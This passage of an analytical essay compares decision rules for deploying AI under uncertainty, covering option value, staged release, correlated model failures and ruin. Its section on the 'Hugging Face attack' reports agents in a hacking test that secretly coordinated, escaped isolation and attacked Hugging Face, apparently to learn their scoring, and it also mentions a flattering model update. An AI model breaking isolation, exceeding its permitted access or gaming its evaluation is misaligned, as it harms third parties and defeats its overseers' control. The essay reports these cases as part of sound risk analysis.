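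If the government made the boundary of catastrophe vague, so that one extra patient never turned an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, it could keep accepting one more patient for a further economic gain until it reached a number it would have rejected at the start. It would then have the same circular preferences. It could avoid them by permitting neither option near the boundary, but then it couldn't decide in those cases.

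Some catastrophes, such as extinction, have a sharp boundary. But Stefánsson argues that a similar problem arises with small probabilities. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. They were almost certainly wrong, but the chance that they were right was not zero, so the lexical rule would have forbidden the experiment regardless of its benefits.

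These objections are serious if the rule is meant as a theory of what matters, but weaker if it is meant as a rough working rule. Bartha and DesRoches mainly argue that the model describes precautionary reasoning accurately, but they also make the practical argument that it may produce better decisions than false precision would when the probabilities are too vague for an exact calculation. Stefánsson accepts that using it could often be justified. For AI, it would be most useful where the difference in danger is large and the benefits are modest.

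A softer way of giving bad outcomes more weight comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, she separates two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is Ellsberg's, that people who can't assign sharp probabilities should assume unfavourable ones. The other is risk avoidance, which gives extra attention to bad outcomes even when the odds are known. Her risk-weighted utility formalizes the second reason. For an option with two outcomes, it is

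worst outcome + *r*(chance of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worst outcome)

where *r* is a function that reflects the person's attitude to risk. If *r* is the chance itself, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use its square, so that a 90% chance of the better outcome counts as 81%. In the smaller table, this halves the acceptable chance of a defect from about 0.2% to 0.1%. So a fairly cautious attitude tightens the standard without making it absolute. The rule still needs a probability, though a cautious regulator could use the top of the credible range.

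### Good enough across many futures

Robust satisficing has had more practical use than most of these rules. Analysts at RAND developed a method around it called robust decision-making. For a study of climate policy published in 2000, David Robalino and Lempert simulated an economy whose inhabitants decide which energy technologies to adopt, to learn when subsidies for cleaner technology would be worth adding to a carbon tax. They used a search program to find 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions instead of choosing one forecast, and then varied the five assumptions that mattered most. In each scenario they measured how far each policy fell short of the best one. They found that the tax and subsidy together could work better than the tax alone if people had varied preferences and the technologies became cheaper or better understood with use.

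The method can also improve the list of options. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of flood defences, where a first round of analysis may suggest new arrangements of walls to test in the next. For an AI release, the analysis might suggest a smaller launch or stronger monitoring.

Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether robust satisficing is also a good rule for the final choice. One difficulty is that "most of the range" has no meaning until someone decides how to measure it. In the smaller table, deployment is good enough in a tenth of the range from 0.01% to 5% if the range is measured in percentage points, but in about 63% of it if each order of magnitude counts equally. Choosing between these measures looks very much like choosing probabilities, which the method was supposed to avoid.

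They suggest a possible solution. Perhaps no single probability in the range is correct, and the range as a whole is the right response to poor evidence. The measure would then show how widely an option is acceptable, not how likely any particular probability is to be right. But they admit that this fits awkwardly with how practitioners talk about "unknown" probabilities, as if there were a true figure to find.

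Robust satisficing also requires someone to decide what counts as good enough, and if the target is ambitious enough, the rule can justify a gamble. If the developer requires an expected value of 90, delay fails across the whole range because it can never bring more than 80. Deployment meets the target in just under 2% of the range, so it ranks higher.

RAND's analysts usually define "good enough" by regret, which compares each option with the best one available, so the result depends on which options are listed. Suppose minimax regret has selected deployment in the table with the threat, and someone then proposes a repair programme that brings 0 if the system is safe, +200 if it is defective and −10,200 if the threat strikes. The programme's largest regret is 10,300, so minimax regret would not select it. But adding it to the list raises deployment's largest regret from 10,000 to 10,200,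 so delay, at 10,100, now ranks ahead of deployment.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to a spoiler in an election. If 60% of voters want a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% want only the tax, the combination wins. If there are two versions of the combination and its supporters split evenly between them, the tax alone wins with 40%. With a fixed standard of what is acceptable, voters can approve both versions, so the extra option does no harm. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard for catastrophes too. If runaway warming were about to make the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could prevent it, no available policy would cause any regret, but the warming would still be a catastrophe. A purely comparative rule for AI would also miss a danger of this kind.

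### What each rule needs to know

| Rule | What the decision-maker needs | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Numerical values and a probability for each state | Comparative, with a margin that depends on the benefits |
| Risk-weighted utility | The same, plus an attitude to risk | Comparative, with more weight on bad outcomes |
| Maximin | A complete list of realistic outcomes and their ranking | Precautionary if some option has an acceptable worst case, otherwise often a tie |
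| Minimax regret | A complete list of realistic outcomes and numerical values | Comparative, against the best option in each state |
| Worst expected value | Numerical values and credible upper and lower probabilities | Precautionary towards whichever option could be worst |
| Robust satisficing | Numerical values, a range, a way to measure it and a target | Precautionary with a fixed target, comparative with one based on regret |
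| Lexical utility | A definition of catastrophe and which option makes it more likely | Zero-risk if a riskless option exists, otherwise comparative |

Maximin and minimax regret use no probabilities, so they depend heavily on which outcomes are listed as realistic, and one doubtful entry can reverse the decision. An upper limit on the probability of a defect is hard to establish, but an error in it has more limited effects. Regulators who can defend even rough probability ranges, both for a defect and for the existing threat, should therefore compare options by their worst expected value over those ranges instead of using either rule. A developer who cites an existing threat as a reason to deploy should have to estimate its probability as carefully as the probability of a defect, and show that nothing safer than the new system would stop it.

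## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

In the last set of examples, delay was worthwhile because it allowed time for a test that always found the defect. Developers often learn less than that from real delays, and they can undo some bad releases. Both facts affect how long it makes sense to wait.

Every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because nobody gets the time back. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working and so loses those hours of work for good. Sunstein distinguishes two more useful senses of the word. In economics, a choice is irreversible if it closes off options that people may want later. In environmental ethics, a loss is irreversible if nothing can replace what is gone, as when a species dies out.

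Whether a decision can be reversed is separate from whether the harm it causes can be. If a company publishes a model's weights and the model turns out to be useful mainly for writing spam, nobody can undo the release, but nothing irreplaceable is lost. If an AI agent deletes the only recordings of a dead language, the company can switch off the agent but can't recover the recordings. After human extinction, neither the decision nor the harm could be reversed.

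The two senses of irreversibility also affect decisions differently. When a choice closes off options, people have a reason to pay something to keep them open, and economists can calculate how much. According to Sunstein, the other sense doesn't favour any particular policy, but it draws attention to losses that a sum of money may not capture. Neither sense is enough by itself to justify precautions, because some irreversible losses, such as losing a wisdom tooth, are minor.

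### Option value in two periods

The economic idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In their example, as Sunstein describes it, an authority must decide whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or open it to logging, and it doesn't yet know which is worth more. If it keeps the forest and later learns that the timber is worth more, it can still log, but it can't undo logging if it learns that the forest was worth more. An ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves out the value of keeping the choice open, called the option value of waiting, and so makes logging look better than it is. Henry (1974) developed the same idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Even someone who has no dislike of risk and cares only about averages should count option value.

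For example, a hypothetical AI system has two periods of useful life. It has a 5% chance of being defective, in which case it yields nothing and causes a single loss of 300. Otherwise it is safe and yields 10 in each period.

deploy now = 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 300 = 19 − 15 = 4

If the choice were now or never, the developer should deploy, because 4 is more than nothing. But suppose the developer can spend the first period on a test that finds every defect:

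wait for a perfect test = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

Waiting gives up 9.5 in expected benefits and avoids an expected loss of 15, so it beats immediate deployment by 5.5. Now suppose instead that the developer can withdraw a defective system after losing only 20:

deploy now, with withdrawal = 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 20 = 18

Deploying at once is now nearly twice as good as waiting. Finally, suppose that withdrawal is impossible again, but the test catches only half of the defects:

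wait for a poor test = 0.95 × 10 − 0.025 × 300 = 2

That is worse than deploying immediately. So waiting is worthwhile only when the harm is hard to undo and the delay provides new information. In this example, the test would have to catch at least 63% of defects to justify the wait.

That threshold depends heavily on how much of the system's useful life the delay uses up, so a poor test can justify a short delay but not a long one. In this example, the delay uses up half. If it used up only a tenth, waiting for the same poor test would be worth 9.6, far more than the 4 from deploying now, and even a test that caught one defect in seven would be good enough to justify waiting.

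*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) defines option value as the gain from choosing after the truth is known rather than choosing now whatever looks best on average. In the example this is 9.5, because a developer who waited and learned nothing would do best never to deploy, which is worth 0. In finance, the value of an option to postpone is what it adds to a now-or-never choice, which here is 5.5. The two values are equal only if deploying at once is no better than waiting and learning nothing, although Fisher argues that they are equivalent. A developer deciding whether to wait should use 5.5, since waiting means giving up the 4 from deploying at once.

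*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument for waiting holds more widely than economists had recognized but fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The argument also relies on Arrow and Fisher's assumption that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning, and the assumption is often false for AI.

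### What makes a release hard to undo

A model that stays on its developer's computers is closer to the case with a loss of 20. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days because it had made the model flatter users. A model whose weights have been released is closer to the case with a loss of 300, because the developer can publish a corrected version but anyone who likes the defect can keep using the old one.

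The contrast is only partial, though. Sunstein notes that foresters can restore even a lost forest at some cost, so reversibility usually depends on how much the reversal costs, and withdrawing a hosted model can be expensive.

Deploying an AI model can be hard to reverse, partly because the developer may not control every copy. If thieves steal the weights of a hosted model, its developer can't recall them, just as it couldn't if it had released them. Switching off a model also doesn't remove what it has already produced, such as instructions for a weapon or a program now running on somebody else's machine.

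Dependence can also make an AI deployment hard to reverse. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Those users mostly missed a favourite chatbot. A bank that has rebuilt its fraud checks around a model has a much stronger reason to resist losing it, and so do the politicians who hear from the bank. Congress blocked the saccharin ban largely because people who relied on the sweetener objected to losing it.

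The loss of human skills can also make the use of AI hard to reverse. If hospitals that use AI in breast screening train fewer radiologists because there is less for them to read, in ten years they may be unable to return to two human readers per mammogram, even if the software is easy to switch off. This kind of irreversibility builds up slowly through many decisions.

Someone also has to notice that there is something to withdraw. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that agents running inside the company had got onto the internet.

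A hosted service is still easier to reverse than released weights. In the two-period example, deploying at once beats waiting for the perfect test as long as withdrawal limits the loss to less than 190, or less than 38 if the test takes only a tenth of the system's life. But releasing weights closes off few options if an equally capable model is already free to download. Releasing them also protects users from losing a model they rely on if the company withdraws it.

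### Acemoglu and Lensman's slow path

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman extend the argument from one release to a whole economy. In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back, and they go on doing damage that grows with the technology's capability.

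Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. A sector should adopt the new technology when

one year's gain from using it > μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector is stuck with it)

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In their illustration these start at 20%, 5% and 50%, so the gain from a year's use has to exceed 0.5% of the loss from being stuck. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero and each should adopt as soon as the new technology was better.

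The best adoption path is gradual and usually speeds up over time. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage adopt the technology first, and the dangerous ones follow once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. The estimated probability of a disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. If damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and the new technology improves by 2.6% a year compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years.

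If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. In this model, faster progress justifies more caution because the potential damage grows with capability, and because a few years' delay matters less when the eventual benefits are large. Under the model's formula, adoption of the faster-improving technology starts earlier, in about year 9 instead of year 18, but is then slower to reach the dangerous sectors. The case for more caution also requires damages that exceed the technology's benefits. When damages are small, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

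The 40- and 60-year figures come from an illustration and aren't forecasts for AI. In it, both technologies start out equally good, so early adopters gain almost nothing. If the new technology started more than 25% better, the least dangerous sectors should adopt it at once. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the parameters are.

Without regulation, companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector would fix both problems but requires detailed knowledge of the damages. A simpler policy bars high-damage sectors from using the technology until a fixed date and leaves the others unrestricted. Acemoglu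 and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind always improves on no regulation, though the regulator has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

### Harms that show only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. The economist Joshua Gans disputes this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls such learning "lab learning" and argues that many harms come to light only when people use a system. Laboratory tests can't easily show what a chatbot does to pupils' motivation over several years, or how employers will rearrange jobs around it. If society learns nothing about such harms by waiting, then waiting only delays the benefits and the discovery of the harms.

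Some invented numbers show how his model works. Suppose a system yields benefits of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does 40 of damage in each period. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of people who use the system, and the regulator can withdraw it after that. Releasing it to everyone has an expected value of 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2 in the first period. Because everyone uses the system, any harm is certain to be discovered, so the regulator keeps the system only if it is harmless, which adds 0.7 × 10 = 7 in the second period. The release is therefore worth 5 overall, but it would not be worth making if nobody learned from it.

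If the regulator can't withdraw the system from those who already have it, the same release isn't worthwhile at any scale. With a 20% chance of harm, the best choice is to release the system to two thirds of people, which is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for releasing it to everyone. With a 26% chance, the best choice is to release it to about half, even though a regulator who expected to learn nothing would release it to nobody. So Gans's argument supports a full-speed release only if it is reversible, and otherwise supports a limited release or sometimes none.

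The argument also applies to harms that people can survive and recognize. Gans is mostly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and sets aside the catastrophes that people fear from more general AI, which no one should learn about by trial. Still, his challenge to anyone who proposes a pause is fair. According to Economic Policy's summary of his work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the case for a pause depends on learning about the harms during the pause.

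In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that scales up a technology it can't scale down again, while people learn about its dangers both from the scaling and from the passage of time. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period and changes as evidence comes in. A company that stays below the cap does so because it sees value in waiting in case bad news arrives, and society gains at least as much from that caution as the company does. The speed limit is also the only policy with this worst-case result that the regulator would still want to keep later on.

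Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof doesn't establish what pace is safe. They leave that question, and who should decide it, to democratic debate. They also wrote that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight because more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm. Their paper is dated 2 June 2026, shortly before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### Delay closes off options too

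Sunstein warns that every option may cause irreversible losses. A country that cuts its emissions by building nuclear plants has spent money it can't recover and taken on dangers that may also be irreversible. The OECD, the economic organization of mostly rich countries, makes a similar point about investments that have only one use, such as fishing fleets. Deaths while a medical AI system waits for approval are irreversible too, and Bostrom's argument about the toll of deaths is of this kind.

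This objection refutes the claim that irreversibility always favours caution, but it doesn't show that the cases for and against waiting are equally strong. In the two-period example, the benefits of 10 a period can already include lives saved, and waiting is still better when the test is good. The comparison depends on how much each choice rules out. A six-week delay loses six weeks of benefits, which can be serious, but a catastrophe could remove the benefits of every later period too.

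The risk of losing a lead to a competitor complicates the comparison, because a delay of weeks could then have permanent effects. Suppose that waiting in the two-period example also carries some chance that a careless rival gets ahead and causes the loss of 300. Without this risk, waiting is worth 5.5 more than deploying, so it is still better if it raises the chance of that loss by less than about 1.8 percentage points. A developer who cites a rival as a reason not to wait should therefore be able to argue that the added risk exceeds this threshold.

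Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates how much a developer could achieve before a rival catches up. His figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. At full speed, a company would need 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so the leader has 30 months. Safety research would have to reduce the final system's danger by a factor of about 57 to make it acceptable. This would take at least 17 months if the company put all its computing power into safety research.

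That fits into 30 months, but only if safety research works about as well as Gan assumes. If it were less than 57% as productive, no plan could meet both the safety target and the deadline. He suggests doing the safety research first. Because the company's computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts development a year late can repeat its original development with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Even at the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. But nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, so a regulator can't yet know whether such a pause would work.

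### Releasing in stages

A developer can pilot a system instead of releasing it to everyone or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes this point about companies that buy AI. A pilot costs something, but it teaches the company how the technology works in its own business, which the company wouldn't learn by only waiting. Either way, the company remains free not to commit.

Suppose the developer in the two-period example releases the system to a tenth of its users in the first period and, unless a defect appears, to everyone in the second. A safe system then yields 1 in the first period and 10 in the second. The result depends on how a defective system behaves.

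| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 4 |
| Wait for a test that finds every defect | 9.5 |
| Wait for a test that finds half of the defects | 2 |
| Release to a tenth; a defect always shows and costs a tenth as much (30) | 8.95 |
| Release to a tenth; a defect shows only half the time | 2.2 |
| Release to a tenth; a defect still costs the full 300 | −4.55 |

When defects show early and do damage in proportion to the number of users, staged release is nearly as good as a perfect test and much better than a poor one. It answers Gans well, because people do use the system. It partly answers the objection about lives, since a developer can start with those who have the most to gain, such as patients with no other treatment. It also lets a company keep up with its rivals to some extent.

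The last row matters most for catastrophic risks. If a single user could cause the full damage, or if the system could escape from a small trial as easily as from a large one, starting small gives up benefits without reducing the danger. In that case, a cautious first stage has to limit what the system can do and who can access it, as well as how many people use it.

Staged release is also difficult when a developer publishes a model's weights. OpenAI tried it in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing the smallest version in February and the largest in November, after it had found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could learn from each release because each version was weaker than the next. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but someone leaked them publicly about a week later. A developer can run a model as a hosted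 service for some months before publishing the weights, but it will learn little in that time about what people will do once they can remove the safeguards.

Slow harms are a problem for any staged release, because a six-week stage can't reveal a loss of skills that takes ten years. Where nobody can wait that long, it may be better to pay to keep the ability to work without AI. A hospital could keep training enough radiologists to read mammograms without it, and a bank could regularly run its fraud checks without the model. This costs money every year and may prove unnecessary.

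## Systemic harm: failures that happen together

Systemic harm arises when many parts of a system fail together or when failure spreads from one part to others. The EU AI Act has its own legal definition of "systemic risk". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a small number of models now underpin products in healthcare, finance and education, so that a fault in one model can reach every product built on it. A trial in one hospital can show how often an AI system fails there, but not how many other hospitals would fail at the same time, because they aren't using the system yet.

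### A thousand sites and one model

Suppose 1,000 hospital pharmacies each employ a person to check prescriptions. Each checker makes a serious error on 2% of days, independently of the others. A company offers to replace them all with one AI model, which works perfectly on 99 days in 100 and fails at every pharmacy at once on the other day. The average numbers of errors a day are:

human checkers = 1,000 × 0.02 = 20

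shared model = 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

The model passes a comparative standard with a margin of zero at every pharmacy, because it halves the risk at each one. On a typical day, between 11 and 29 people make an error, and a day with 40 or more human errors would come about once in 60 years. But the model's errors come a thousand at a time. The chance of this is 1% each day, so the chance of at least one such day in a year is 1 − 0.99^365, or about 97%.

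Which is worse depends on how many errors other people can handle at once. Suppose a central team can correct a certain number each day before the errors hurt anyone.

| Errors the team can correct in a day | Harmful errors a year, human checkers | Harmful errors a year, shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,300 | 3,650 |
| 10 | 3,650 | 3,610 |
| 20 | 640 | 3,580 |
| 50 | almost none | 3,470 |
| 500 | none | 1,830 |
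| 1,000 | none | none |

The model is better if there is no team to correct errors, or only a tiny one. But if a team can correct 50 errors a day, the human checkers are far better, because the team catches nearly all of their errors and is overwhelmed by the model's, which come all at once. The better people are at coping with scattered failures, the more they lose by replacing them with simultaneous ones. A team large enough for all 1,000 pharmacies would solve the problem, but it would have little to do on the other 361 days of the year.

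Insurers face the same difficulty. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers may be able to absorb one client's large loss but can't easily price losses that hit many clients at once when an AI provider fails. Similarly, a hospital whose computers go down can normally send patients to a neighbouring hospital, but this doesn't help if that hospital's computers are down too.

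Damage can also grow faster than the number of failures. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give the example of a fall from 10 metres, which injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre. If a day's damage grew with the square of the number of errors, the model would do about 24 times as much damage as the human checkers. Even if ten times the errors did only 15 times the damage, that would cancel the model's advantage.

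The example is unfair to the model in one respect, because human errors aren't always independent. If a faulty circular misled all 1,000 checkers on one day in 200, they too would have a disastrous day in most years. A regulator therefore needs to know how strongly failures are correlated under both options. It can then keep a comparative standard but compare how often each option would exceed what the team can handle, instead of comparing averages. Better measurement could remove this limit, at least for failures common enough to be counted.

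### Do different models fail independently?

The obvious remedy is to use several models. If the 1,000 pharmacies split equally among ten models that failed independently, the average would still be ten errors a day, but a typical bad day would affect only 100 pharmacies. There would be about 35 bad days a year, but more than 300 pharmacies would fail together less than once in a thousand years.

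This works only if the models don't share their faults. Researchers first studied the problem in software that ranks job applicants and borrowers. They called it algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop, which a single disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate for each user and nothing unusual goes wrong. Employers who use separate methods may spot good candidates whom others have overlooked. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made decision-makers' outcomes more similar. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that many products build on, had mixed effects that depended on how people adapted it.

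*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. For 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, the rate was 60%, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. For 349 models on 12,032 questions, most of which had more options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

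A majority vote doesn't help much when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same among models that judge other models' answers. Developers often rely on agreement among several such judges. On 400 pairs of answers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, whereas three independent judges with the same individual accuracy would reach about 98%.

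Hossain and colleagues convert correlation into an effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the actual number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent judges to 1 for identical ones. Ten judges built from smaller open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand would be worth fewer than five. Mixing strong and weak models helped more, because they shared few errors. Adding five of the smaller models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier judges alone.

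The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often they all fail together. Suppose there are three models and four equally common kinds of day. On the first kind, all three fail, and on each of the others, a different one fails alone. Each model fails half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as independent models would. But all three fail together on 25% of days, compared with 12.5% for independent models. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure for 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%, and some of the 17 may have had wrong answer keys, which would make every model look wrong.

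The evidence on whether models are becoming more alike is mixed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models' coding failures were more distinct from those of other models. But repeated attempts by the same model still tended to fail on the same inputs, so running one model several times gives little protection.

Models can also fail together just because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data of the kind Kim and colleagues used and allowed for differences in difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so blind spots the models shared could look like hard questions. This happened when they included only OpenAI's models,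 and the correlation between those models reappeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that any measure of monoculture depends on which baseline and models the analyst chooses.

Models may fail together because they share a fault or because some cases are hard for every model. A regulator estimating how many pharmacies will fail on a given day doesn't need to know which, since the damage is the same. The cause matters when comparing models with people, because human checkers would also fail on cases that are hard for everyone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) provides the best evidence on this comparison. It found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough, but the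 gap is large.

Regulators could obtain better figures fairly easily. Kim and colleagues point out that many benchmarks already put the same questions to every model, and urge the organisations that run them to track correlations between models' errors. Giving people the same tests would supply the human baseline. Rare joint failures are harder to measure, since even a year of daily records without one can't rule out a 0.5% chance of one each day.

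### When agreement does no harm

Correlated decisions aren't always worse. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the fear that an applicant rejected by a shared hiring algorithm will never find work. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. A shared algorithm might also make discrimination easier to detect. Hedden and Raghavan find it a stronger objection that employers with a single algorithm lose the benefit of several opinions, though a shared system could in principle combine several algorithms.

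Kim and colleagues' simulations partly support them. When each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants and chose its language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people randomly, the figure would have been near zero. But when each firm had one job to fill, applicants got jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model, because the most sought-after people had more offers to choose from.

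That defence depends on a fixed number of jobs, so that one person's rejection makes room for somebody else. Safety failures don't offset each other in this way, since a wrong prescription at one pharmacy doesn't prevent one at another.

Agreement among traders can make prices more or less accurate, depending on whether their shared belief is true. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and found that the behaviour of more capable models was more strongly correlated, even after allowing for their shared response to a mispriced asset. They then simulated a market in which AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had sound information, each increase in their share of the market brought the price closer to the asset's true value. When they all read commentary claiming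 that the asset was worth 25–30% less than it appeared to be, adding more AI traders made the price less accurate. In a market of only AI traders, the error reached five to seven times the baseline.

Each version of that second experiment had only three runs, and none included human traders, who might also have believed the commentary. But the experiment shows how a comparison could mislead a regulator. A trial during an ordinary month would have found the AI traders better, and the result would have looked even better with more of them. Stress tests with false shared information would catch this problem, but testers can only try the falsehoods they think of.

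### The Hugging Face attack

The failures described so far have a common cause, but failures can also spread from one system to another. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents in a test of hacking ability, and each was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test would score them. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

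The incident also had a common cause, since OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, but that alone doesn't explain its scale. Suppose solo tests had shown that an agent had a 1% chance of joining such an attack. If 1,200 agents acted independently, we would expect about 12 to join, and practically never as many as 50. Once agents can recruit each other, the rate for one agent in isolation is a poor guide to how a group will behave. Even if a developer had shown that each agent was less likely to break the rules than a human contractor, that comparison would not have measured the risk from the group.

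Testing agents in groups would remove only part of this limit, since a deployed population may be far larger than any test, and new abilities may appear only at that size. Measurement is difficult even afterwards. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models fleets of agents that share a foundation model. In these models, backups, monitoring and the ability to undo mistakes control the failures peculiar to single agents, but only structural changes reduce the risk they all share. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper does not solve the problem of estimating the severity and spread of such failures from real data. If a company claims its fleet is "no worse" than the human staff it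 replaces, there is therefore no good way yet to measure whether that is true.

### Taleb's argument from ruin

Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit comparisons for harms that stay local. They reserve the precautionary principle for ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and leaves no possibility of recovery. Their argument starts with repetition. If each exposure carries an independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* exposures is

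1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A 1% chance of ruin each year comes to about 63% over a century. Even a one in 10,000 chance per exposure makes ruin more likely than not after about 6,900 exposures. Anyone who accepts such a risk as a reasonable one-off has the same reason to accept it next time.

Averages can hide this completely. Suppose a gambler bets everything, every round, on a game with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. The average gain is 20% a round, so after ten rounds the average fortune is more than six times the original. Yet about 994 gamblers in 1,000 have nothing left, and the other six have 1,024 times what they started with. A person who plays with their own savings, or a civilization that has only one history, gets one of these two outcomes rather than the average.

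A serious limit of comparative standards is that they can miss risk that accumulates over time. A technology with a 1% chance of causing ruin each year is never riskier than it was the year before, so a standard that looks only one year ahead would keep approving it until the disaster. The comparison has to cover the total chance of ruin over a long period. If a society were willing to accept a 1% chance of ruin in a century, it could accept only about a one in 10,000 chance each year.

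But repetition makes ruin almost certain only if the yearly chance of ruin doesn't fall fast enough. If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the total chance over all future time is under 10%. Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, which makes every option with any chance of ruin equally bad, including the safest one. The argument from repetition doesn't depend on that assumption.

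#### Ruin through inaction

The first objection is that doing nothing can also lead to ruin. Supporters of genetically modified crops make a version of this argument when they warn of famine without the crops. Taleb and colleagues reply that this is like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They argue that hunger has other remedies, such as burning less American corn as fuel, and that a new technology may bring systemic risks of its own. They would rather remove the source of a danger than add something new to counter it.

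This answer works only when a safer remedy exists. Suppose a civilization faces a 0.1% chance of ruin each year from existing dangers, or 9.5% over a century. Launching an AI system would add a one-time 2% chance of ruin, then halve the yearly risk. The total risk over the century would fall to 6.8%, so the argument from repetition supports launching. The same is true for any launch risk up to about 4.9%.

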